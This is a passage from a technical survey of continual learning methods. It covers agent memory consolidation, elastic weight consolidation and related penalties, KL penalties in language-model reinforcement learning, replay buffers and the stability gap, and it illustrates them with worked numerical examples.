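Raw records grow with every task, so an agent that runs long enough has to compress them. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this less often and with more evidence. After each session, a language model adds notes without reading or changing the old ones. Every eight or ten sessions, a second model, the consolidator, takes the new notes and any older ones the agent has used recently, and writes a new set to replace them. It can look up the raw record behind each note. Anything it leaves out of the new set disappears from the active notes.

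Ye and colleagues train the consolidator by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a set of notes $S$ is the agent's average score with those notes, $U(S)$, plus a weighted bonus:

$$r_{cf} = U(S) - \mathbb{E}\left[U(\tilde{S})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{S}$ is the same set with a random fraction of the notes hidden. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time with all its notes and 50% with some of them hidden, the bonus is 0.10. If hiding notes makes no difference, they were redundant and the bonus is zero. If success rises to 65%, the bonus is −0.05. Comparing results with and without the hidden notes helps avoid the memory-reward trap.

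On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, the system succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 28.7% with no memory and 34.1% with the best other memory method. The system's notes took up about 6,900 tokens, a twelfth as many as that method's. Its lead was smaller on two kinds of task that the consolidator had not trained on, with scores of 60.2% against 58.4% on household tasks and 52.3% against 52.0% on web navigation.

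Offline rewriting alone was not enough. An untrained consolidator with the same tools and schedule made the notes just as compact but reached only 31.4% on ScienceWorld, barely better than no memory. On household tasks it reached 59.2%, so training mattered much less there. On ScienceWorld, consolidating after every ten sessions worked better than consolidating after every session, as the results of Zhang and colleagues would suggest. It also worked better than waiting for 20 sessions, which gave the consolidator more material than it could handle well.

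The trained consolidator could also compress too much. In one household task, the agent must examine an object under a lamp, so it helps to know where both are. The untrained consolidator kept such details, while the trained one replaced them with general advice about examining objects and did worse on the task. The raw records still contained the locations, but only the consolidator could read those records. The agent might have avoided the error if it could have consulted them during the task.

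### Writing memories into weights without training

Notes only help if the agent retrieves the right ones. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) presents CLAM, a system that instead turns past conversations into a low-rank adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning could also do this, but it needs many gradient steps for each user. CLAM uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Once trained, the hypernetwork produces an adapter in a single pass, with no gradient steps.

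The hypernetwork keeps a fixed number of memory slots, which together form its state $Q$. It reads each session in the light of this state, extracts new content $x_t$ for each slot, and updates the slot:

$$Q_t = \text{LN}\left((1-g_t)\,Q_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t\right)$$

LN rescales the result so its size does not drift over many sessions. Apart from this rescaling, the formula is the two-speed update with a variable rate. The hypernetwork sets $g_t$ between 0 and 1 for every slot and session, so one slot can hold a lasting fact while another takes in new information. After the last session, the hypernetwork converts the slots into an adapter whose size does not depend on the number of sessions. CLAM also retrieves passages from the original conversations, since a fixed-size memory cannot keep every name and date.

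Suri and Manocha tested three models with two to seven billion parameters on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The models answered 22% to 24% of the questions correctly with the adapter alone, 41% to 48% with retrieved passages alone, and 48% to 55% with both. The adapter helped most when retrieval missed the relevant passage, adding 12 to 15 percentage points. When the researchers supplied the right passages, the adapter still added about five points on two models but nothing on the third.

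The evidence that the memory accumulates well across sessions is weaker. Discarding the state after every session lowered the adapter's score by about five points on two models but slightly raised it on the third. Replacing the learned gate with one that always overwrites the slots lowered the score by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. On LongMemEval-S, which has histories 4.5 times as long, adding the adapter to retrieval raised the score by 1.7 to 6.4 points, though the smaller gains could be due to chance.

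Whether the adapter outperforms ordinary fine-tuning depends on the length of the history. On a subset of LoCoMo, fine-tuning all the weights on each conversation gave 33% to 39% accuracy without retrieval, compared with 18% to 22% for the adapter. On LongMemEval-S, which has longer histories, fine-tuning fell to between 5% and 8%, while the adapter reached 15% to 16%. Fine-tuning was less accurate the further back the evidence was, but the adapter's accuracy stayed level.

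Building the adapter took about 10 seconds per conversation, compared with 50 for full fine-tuning and 35 to 1,550 for systems that extract notes. Because the main weights never change, a bad adapter cannot damage the model permanently. But each base model needs its own hypernetwork, which must first be trained with gradients on a large collection of synthetic conversations.

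## Regularisation penalties on changing important weights

Unlike CLAM, which keeps the main weights fixed, regularisation methods change them but penalise those changes in the training loss. The penalty is larger for the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Bayes' rule. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the data of an old and a new task, Bayes' rule gives

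$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. The old data matter only through the middle term, the posterior, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights after the old task. A learner that kept the whole posterior could discard the old data without loss, but the full posterior for a large network is impossible to compute or store.

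EWC approximates it. Training on the old task ended at weights $\theta_A$, where the posterior has a peak. The slope there is zero, so close to the peak only the curvature matters, and keeping just the curvature turns the posterior into a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $\theta_A$. The bell is narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the old solution. A full description of the curvature needs a number for every pair of weights. EWC keeps one number per weight, the Fisher information:

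$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta_A}$$

This is the average squared gradient of the log probability that the network gives to an answer $y$ for an input $x$. With the Gaussian in place of the posterior, the training loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

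In the strict derivation, $\lambda$ is the number of old examples, but in practice engineers tune it. Suppose the new loss for each weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2$, the old weights are 0 and $\lambda = 1$. Each weight then moves to $1/(1 + F_i)$, so a weight with a Fisher value of 9 moves to 0.1, and one with a value of 0.1 moves to about 0.91.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST digits, giving each task its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved much more of the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly, while EWC learned both. On sets of ten Atari games, agents learned to play several games with EWC but never more than one at a time without it. The EWC agents also kept a separate store of recent experience for each game and a few game-specific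 parameters, so the penalty was not solely responsible for their performance.

### Where the approximation fails

If the old loss is quadratic and the learner knows its full curvature, the penalty equals the old loss up to a constant, so training ends at the same weights as training on all the data at once. The two-loss example covered the case where the old loss is not quadratic and the new solution lies far away, but the penalty can also be inaccurate close to the anchor, for other reasons.

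One error comes from ignoring how pairs of weights interact. Suppose the old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$ and both weights start at 0. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the old loss at zero, but a penalty with one number per weight rises to 1. Raising both by 1 increases the old loss to 2, but the penalty is still 1, half the actual increase.

The Fisher values can also be poor estimates of curvature. Many implementations compute them from the labels in the old data, which gives the empirical Fisher. Suppose a network chooses between two labels and gives the right one probability $p$. The squared gradient with respect to the score (logit) behind that probability is $(1-p)^2$, and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. Both are 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. When $p$ is 0.99, the squared gradient is 0.0001 and the curvature is 0.0099, so the penalty is 99 times too weak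 for an example that the network has learned well. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies these vanishing gradients as the reason EWC underestimates importance, and reports that a correction called logits reversal consistently improves the results.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, offers a reading of the empirical Fisher that does not involve curvature at all. If $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on old example $n$, a change $\Delta$ in the weights alters that loss by about $g_n \cdot \Delta$. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives

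$$\sum_n (g_n \cdot \Delta)^2 = \Delta^\top \Big(\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\Big)\Delta$$

and the matrix in the middle is the empirical Fisher, apart from a constant factor. On this reading EWC tries to hold every old example's loss where it is. It therefore charges as much for an improvement on an old example as for an equal deterioration.

### Other measures of importance

Three related methods differ from EWC mainly in what they measure:

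| Method | Importance of a weight | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Squared gradient of the log probability, at the end of a task | Old weights |
| Synaptic intelligence | How much the weight's own movement lowered the loss during training | Old weights |
| Memory-aware synapses | How strongly the weight affects the size of the network's outputs | Old weights |
| Learning without forgetting | None | Old outputs on the new task's inputs |

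Synaptic intelligence, which Chaudhry and colleagues tested under the name Path Integral, keeps its record while the network trains. At every step it multiplies a weight's movement by the gradient, with the sign reversed, and adds the result to a total $\omega$. In the version that Erden (2026), in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, compared with a new method, importance grows at each consolidation by

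$$\frac{\omega}{d^2 + \xi}$$

where $d$ is how far the weight has moved, $\xi = 0.1$ prevents division by zero, and negative values count as zero. If two weights each lowered the loss by 0.2, but one moved 0.1 and the other moved 1, their importances are 1.8 and 0.18. The weight that achieved as much over a shorter distance probably lies in a more sharply curved direction.

Memory-aware synapses uses only the sensitivity of the outputs, so it needs no labels and is easy to apply. However, *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* finds that it also protects weights the old task does not need.

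Learning without Forgetting lets the weights change freely as long as the network's behaviour on the old task stays the same. It saves a copy of the old network, runs it on the new task's inputs, and penalises the learner when its outputs differ from the copy's. This needs no old data, but it checks the old behaviour only on the new task's inputs, which the old task may never have contained.

### How protection accumulates

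In EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights from the end of that task. In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) shows that this counts the earliest data more than once, because the weights at the end of the second task already reflect the penalty for moving away from the first task's weights.

If three tasks have equal curvature and best weights of 0, 1 and 2, training on all of them together gives the average, 1. With EWC, the learner reaches 0 after the first task and 0.5 after the second. On the third, separate anchors at 0 and 0.5 stop it at $(0 + 0.5 + 2)/3 \approx 0.83$, too close to the first task's best weight. Huszár's version adds up the importances and uses a single anchor at the latest weights, so the learner stops at $(2 \times 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1$, the same as training on all three together.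 It stores only that anchor and the running total of importances, however many tasks there are. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) calls this form, known as Online EWC, the more mathematically sound one.

The running total makes the learner steadily harder to move. Let every task have curvature $h$. After $T$ tasks the anchor has strength $Th$, and a new task with its best weight at $c$ pulls with strength $h$. The learner minimises

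$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta - c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}Th(\theta - \theta_T)^2$$

so it moves from $\theta_T$ by

$$\theta_{T+1} - \theta_T = \frac{c - \theta_T}{T+1}$$

After nine tasks, the learner moves one tenth of the way to the new task's optimum, and after 99 tasks, one hundredth. If the first nine tasks have their optimum at 0 and all later tasks have theirs at 1, the learner needs nine later tasks to get halfway.

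A learner can limit this by letting old importance decay. If it multiplies the running total by a factor $\gamma$ before each new task, the fraction of the distance it covers becomes

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T+1}}$$

which never falls below $1 - \gamma$:

| Earlier tasks | No decay | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

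Whether the small step is a fault depends on how much the old tasks still matter. Suppose nine tasks have their optimum at 0 and a tenth has its optimum at 1, each with a loss of half the squared distance. If all ten still matter, moving to 0.1 gives a total loss of 0.45, the lowest possible, while moving to 0.5 gives 1.25. If the nine old tasks are obsolete, only the tenth loss matters, and it is 0.41 at 0.1 but 0.13 at 0.5. The accumulated importance is the same in both cases, so someone has to choose $\gamma$ using knowledge of how quickly tasks become obsolete.

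*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) presents MESU, a method that builds controlled forgetting into the Bayesian update. The paper uses the term "catastrophic remembering" for the failure in which old knowledge blocks new learning. On a long sequence of scrambled-digit tasks, MESU avoided both catastrophic remembering and catastrophic forgetting without being told when one task ended and the next began.

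### Choosing the strength and the schedule

Erden's tests show how much these methods depend on their settings. Erden trained a network on MNIST digits one class at a time, in blocks of five images with 20 gradient steps each, and went through all ten digits 20 times. The penalty strength varied over several orders of magnitude, with ten random seeds.

At the usual strength of about 1, synaptic intelligence had no effect. The squared movement of the weights within a block was around one millionth, and the penalty's gradient was under 1% of the task's. Strengths from 300 to 3,000 all gave a final accuracy of about 80%, compared with 66% for the plain network. Memory-aware synapses did best at 0.03, with 87%, and learning without forgetting at 3, with 73%. The right strength therefore depends on the scale of the importance values it multiplies, and a comparison that copies the usual strength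 may be testing a penalty that has no effect. Erden says that memory-aware synapses was also inert at a strength of 1, which is hard to reconcile with its best setting being far lower.

The methods also need a schedule for consolidation, the step that makes the current weights the new anchor. In the table, retention is the share of a digit's accuracy that remained when the digit next appeared, averaged over its early appearances.

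| Steps between consolidations | Synaptic intelligence, final accuracy | Synaptic intelligence, retention | Memory-aware synapses, final accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 66.3% | 10% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 22% | 81.8% |
| 7 | 87.9% | 29% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 43% | 84.0% |
| 20 (one block) | 80.3% | 34% | 83.6% |
| 200 (all ten digits) | 32.9% | 11% | 62.4% |

Consolidating at every step keeps the anchor at the current weights, so the penalty is always zero. Consolidating only once per round leaves the anchor ten digits out of date. Accuracy varied much less at intermediate frequencies, and whether consolidation coincided with a change of digit made little difference.

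Retention was low throughout, even where final accuracy was high. The networks forgot most of what they had learned about each digit and relearned it quickly when it came back. When Erden showed each digit in one long run and never again, the accuracy of both synaptic intelligence and memory-aware synapses fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. Erden had tuned both methods on the repeating stream, so other settings might have done better. The test was also hard, because the network had to choose among all ten digits while seeing only one at a time.

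### The KL penalty in language models

Developers usually train a language model further after its initial training, for example by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Many add a penalty that keeps the model's behaviour, instead of its weights, near a reference model. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the standard objective as

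$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference and $\beta$ sets the strength. The KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

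If the reference model assigns two answers a probability of 50% each and the trained model assigns them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero only when both models assign the same probabilities.

For small weight changes, the KL penalty is almost the same as EWC. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CFA* that the KL divergence from the reference is, to leading order, a quadratic penalty weighted by the Fisher information. But the KL penalty compares the models' outputs at every step, while EWC measures the Fisher information once and keeps it fixed. Kumar and colleagues found that, within about 120 steps of 600-step reinforcement-learning runs, the weights left the region where this fixed approximation was reliable.

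The choice of prompts matters as well. The usual penalty compares the models on prompts from the new task, so a model training on mathematics feels no pull when its behaviour on medical questions changes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{old}}$$

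where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{old}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1. A divergence of 0.02 gives a limit of 1, which rules nothing out. The guarantee is therefore weak for long answers, and the divergence on new prompts provides no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

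### Why on-policy training may forget less

On-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it has just written, may also keep the model near its starting point without any penalty. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate answers from another source. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared many settings of each method, without a KL penalty, on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and on a simulated robot task. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

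Their explanation relies on the fact that a task often has many correct solutions. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another, and 0.5 to wrong ones. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a divergence of 0.69 from the original distribution. Fine-tuning on only the rarer correct answer leads to a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering out a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. They extend the result to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards under simplifying assumptions, including that the set of possible policies is convex, which is not true of real networks.

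To test whether distance from the original model accounts for forgetting, they trained a small network to label digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as correct for an even image. They then measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for weight changes scaled by the Fisher information. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the 96% figure but omits that it comes from the small network.

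Shenfeld and colleagues strengthen the case with two further experiments. When they chose the labels that required the least change from the original network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on science questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers resembled ordinary fine-tuning. The protection therefore did not come from learning from mistakes. They leave open why a change on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

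### Tests of the distance explanation

Later measurements mostly find a weaker link between distance and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning moves the model less and causes less forgetting, but reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, although each figure was calculated from only six runs. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had drifted equally far by a different measure of distance, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

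Training on a model's own answers (on-policy data) does not always reduce forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. At the same learning rate, models trained on-policy forgot slightly more than models trained off-policy in nearly every comparison. Lowering the learning rate had a much larger effect, and with one form of the loss it removed most of the forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. These results are evidence against on-policy data as a general remedy, but they are consistent with the idea that smaller changes do less harm.

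Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because the models had probably already been trained on similar data. They trained models that process both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model, with backward transfer calculated from the reported averages. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement-learning methods that score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

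| Method | Learning accuracy | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 points |
| GRPO with KL penalty on new prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 points |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but still forgot a great deal. The KL penalty helped on this model, but it lowered learning accuracy at all three model sizes and did not reliably raise the final average.

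Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, adds a penalty to GSPO. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises the absolute size of any further change to them. Marking random weights instead gave a final average of 56.2%, no better than GSPO alone. Penalising the squared change to the weights that moved most gave only 57.4%. A squared penalty pulls very weakly on a weight that has since moved only slightly, which also made the usual penalty strength useless in Erden's tests. An absolute penalty pulls equally hard however far the weight has moved.

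Kumar and colleagues found that average scores can hide forgetting even after a single new task. They trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one domain at a time and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. Averages stayed roughly level because some abilities improved, but one model lost 67% of its score on a counting benchmark. The worst loss was 36% with a KL penalty on the new task's prompts and 94% with EWC, whose frozen Fisher values had probably become misleading. Four text-only models forgot far less, which may partly explain why Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model results look more favourable.

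Kumar and colleagues propose a remedy, CFA, which penalises differences between the trained model's predictions and the original's on sequences of random tokens. The penalty gives more weight to positions where the original model was choosing among a few likely tokens. With CFA, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across all nine combinations of domain and model size. With enough random sequences, CFA worked at least as well as using real examples chosen to cover five kinds of ability. Most results come from single runs, though three repetitions of one setting agreed. Kumar and colleagues also prove that although random inputs can prevent incidental drift, protecting an ability that closely overlaps with the new task requires examples with relevant content.

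## Replay of old examples during new training

Replay keeps some of the old data and mixes it into the new training data, so training still minimises the old loss along with the new one. Penalty methods instead use a record of the old weights or outputs.

### The algorithm

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, describe a version with a memory of fixed size, called a buffer. For every batch of ten new examples, the learner draws ten old ones at random from the buffer, takes one gradient step on all twenty, and then updates the buffer with the new examples. Each step lowers an estimate of the combined loss

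$$L(\theta) = L_{new}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where the sum runs over the $M$ stored examples and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Equal numbers of old and new examples correspond to $\lambda = 1$.

Reservoir sampling decides which examples to keep when nobody knows how long the stream will be. The first $M$ examples go straight into the buffer. After that, the $n$-th example enters with probability $M/n$ and overwrites a random slot, so it removes any particular older example with probability $1/n$. The chance that an older example is still there is therefore

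$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}$$

which is the same for every example so far. With 100 slots, it is 10% after 1,000 examples and 1% after 10,000.

Giving every example an equal chance of being stored can still leave some classes with no stored examples. If 85 slots hold a random sample from 85 equally common classes, each class has about a 37% chance of being left out. A ring buffer avoids this by reserving the same number of slots for each class and keeping that class's latest examples. Chaudhry and colleagues compared random sampling and the ring buffer on 17 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, with one pass through the data. They also tested A-GEM, a faster version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which uses stored examples only to correct the gradient from new data.

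| Method | One example per class | 13 examples per class |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replay with ring buffer | 56.2% | 64.3% |
| Replay with reservoir sampling | 53.1% | 68.5% |
| A-GEM | 54.9% | 63.1% |

Without stored examples, plain training reached 40.6% accuracy and EWC 41.2%, while training on all the tasks together reached 68.3%. On all four datasets in the study, the ring buffer did better with one example per class, and reservoir sampling did better with the largest buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to the ring buffer once any class has only one stored example left.

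The mixing ratio also determines how far a new task can move the learner. In the earlier example, nine tasks have their optimum at 0 and a tenth has its optimum at 1. Accumulated EWC penalties let the learner move only to 0.1, but replay with half of each batch from the new task lets it move to 0.5. Equal batches keep the learner plastic over a long sequence, but they fit the old tasks less well because each gets only an eighteenth of the batch. Setting $\lambda = 9$ would weight all ten tasks equally and bring the learner back to 0.1.

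### Stored outputs and generated examples

A buffer can also hold the old model's outputs. The loss on a stored example then has two parts, one for the right label and one for staying close to the old probabilities:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{old}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The old model's probabilities contain more information than the label, such as which wrong answers it rated more likely than others. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (Hickok, 2025) uses a loss based on such probabilities.

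Other methods generate imitations of old examples. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, describe replay in which a generative model learns to imitate the inputs of earlier tasks. This saves storage, but the generator must also retain the old tasks. A language model needs no separate generator, because it already produces text like its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use a frozen copy of the model to generate the replay data before training on a new task begins.

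### Why replay is less likely to trap a learner

Replay, unlike a penalty, computes the old loss at the learner's current weights, so distance from the old solution does not by itself make the estimate less accurate. If the losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, a random sample of 100 estimates their average with a standard error of 0.1, however far the weights are from the old solution. This is why a learner with the old data could reach the better solution near 1 in the two-loss example.

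Replay can still leave a learner at a local optimum of the combined loss. The standard error of 0.1 also assumes that the weights do not depend on the sample, but training fits them to the stored examples. With a small buffer, the loss on those examples can fall to zero while the true loss on the old data stays high.

### Small buffers, computing costs and old mistakes

Chaudhry and colleagues tested how much this memorisation matters by storing one rotated example of each of the ten digits from one task, then training on a second task with a different rotation. The network had reached 85% accuracy on the first task. Further training on the ten stored examples alone lowered that to 40%. When the network trained on the stored examples together with the second task, it still memorised them perfectly but did better on the first task than a network trained on the second task alone. The new data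 limited the overfitting, most effectively when the two rotations were similar. When the second task's digits were almost upside down, accuracy on the first task fell to 30%, lower than with the stored examples alone.

Larger datasets need larger buffers. Harun and Kanan (2024), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, trained a network on a stream of three million images with DER++, a replay method that stores the network's old outputs. Reducing the buffer from 192,000 images to 24,000 lowered final accuracy from 53.4% to 44.7%. Training on all the images together reached 65.4%. In reinforcement learning, however, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports only slightly more forgetting with 5 million stored experiences than with 450 million.

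Replay also takes computing time. With equal numbers of old and new examples, the learner processes twice as many examples as in plain training. Chaudhry and colleagues measured a smaller increase in time on CIFAR-100, from 87 to 116 seconds, probably because batches of ten left much of the processor idle. Computing time would come closer to doubling for a large model that already keeps its hardware busy.

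The old data are sometimes unavailable. Marek and colleagues point out that the original training data of language models are often proprietary or too large to handle. A developer may also have had to delete personal data. If the model memorised those data, it could reproduce them when it generates examples for replay.

Replay preserves old mistakes along with old knowledge. If a stored photograph has the wrong label, each replay trains the model on that label again. Replaying the old model's stored outputs can also preserve errors that correct labels would have fixed. Suppose the old model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. Reversing these probabilities gives a KL penalty of 1.76, the same as if the old model had been right and the new one wrong. Marek and colleagues used such a penalty but did not test how much it slows the correction of errors.

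### The stability gap

Even when replay preserves accuracy on old tasks by the end of a new task, that accuracy can drop sharply during training. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply at the start of each new task, then partly recovered. They named this pattern the stability gap.

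To measure it, they averaged the lowest accuracy the network reached on each earlier task at any step after learning that task. On 100 classes of photographs split into 20 tasks, a network with replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its average minimum was 0.5%, so it had failed almost completely on nearly every old task, each at some point after learning it. Testing only every 1,000 steps raised the measured average minimum to 3.6%, because the tests missed the lowest points.

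The gap grows with the difference between tasks. In a test with rotated digits, De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees. Final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They explain that replay has little effect at first. When the new task begins, the network already fits the stored examples, so their loss has almost no gradient and the new examples determine the first steps. The gradient from the stored examples becomes large only after the weights have moved and performance on the old task has started to fall. The network then relearns the old task. EWC has the same weakness because its penalty has no gradient at the weights learned on the old task, and De Lange and colleagues found the gap with EWC too.

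The old loss can rise temporarily even when training uses it exactly, as an example with two weights shows. Let the old loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and the new loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x + y - 1)^2$, with both weights starting at 0. Moving only $y$ to 1 would solve the new task without raising the old loss. But the old loss has zero gradient at the start, so the first step of gradient descent on the sum moves both weights equally. With a step size of 0.25, the old loss rises from 0 to 0.049 in two steps, then falls to 0.002 by step 20.

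Real networks behave similarly. When Hess and colleagues gave a network all the data from every earlier task, its accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began. A larger or better-chosen buffer therefore cannot prevent these drops by itself. *Chunking* (2023) reports similar drops even without a change of task, at the start of each new portion of data from the same distribution.

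In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested four algorithms, with 50 runs of each, on three pole-balancing tasks. The tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each transformed the measurements differently. The agents kept practising every earlier task, yet with all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one switch before recovering partly or fully. This drop is the stability gap. For two algorithms, moving the weights in a straight line between the solutions before and after the switch would have kept the reward on the first task almost unchanged. For the other two, performance also dropped along the straight line, so a path that avoids the drop, if one exists, would have to be curved.

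The evidence is mixed on whether closing the gap improves final performance. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports a method that narrowed the gap without improving final performance. Hess and colleagues combined replay with gradient corrections and found no consistent benefit. Harun and Kanan narrowed the gap and improved final accuracy, but they changed four things at once. They initialized the output weights for new classes from average features, softened the training labels, limited most changes to low-rank adapters, and froze the output weights of old classes. Final accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.3%, close to the 70.7% of a network trained on all the data together. Some of these changes also help a network learn new classes, so the smaller gap may not have caused the improvement.

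Accuracy on old data can drop temporarily during new training, which can mislead anyone who judges a run early. Harun and Kanan took a network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained it to recognize 365 kinds of place in five sessions of 600 steps each. With ordinary replay of all the old data, the network needed 30, 450, 10, 360 and 10 steps in the five sessions to regain 97% of the ImageNet accuracy of a network trained on the old and new data together. It never reached 99% of that accuracy. Someone who ended the second session after 300 steps would have stopped before the network recovered to 97%, and might have concluded that replay had failed. Testing only at the end of the session would have avoided that mistake but missed the drop.

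### A replay phase after each task

Hickok tested whether replay works better if most of it comes after the new task. The learner sees few old examples while it learns the task, then trains only on a balanced sample from all earlier classes. Hickok calls this second phase consolidation, although it does not transfer anything between a fast and a slow store. If $r$ is the number of old examples per new one during the task, and the second phase uses a fraction $c$ of the examples saved by keeping $r$ below 1, the total amount of replay relative to equal mixing is

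$$r + c(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.25$ and $c = 0.27$, the total is about 45%.

Hickok trained a vision transformer, a type of image network, on 600 ImageNet classes and then on 20 tasks of six new classes each. The table gives the average accuracy on the new tasks when the network learned them in sequence. Replay amounts are percentages of the number of new examples.

| Replay during the task | Replay afterwards | Total replay | Final accuracy |
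|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 73.8% |
| 45% | 0% | 45% | 72.6% |
| 25% | 20% | 45% | 74.2% |
| 25% | 75% | 100% | 76.1% |

The separate phase matched ordinary replay with 55% fewer old examples. Because the learner still has to process the new examples, the total fell by only about 28%, from 200 examples to 145 for every 100 new ones. In a second test, which also measured accuracy on the original 600 classes, the same reduction in replay again barely changed accuracy.

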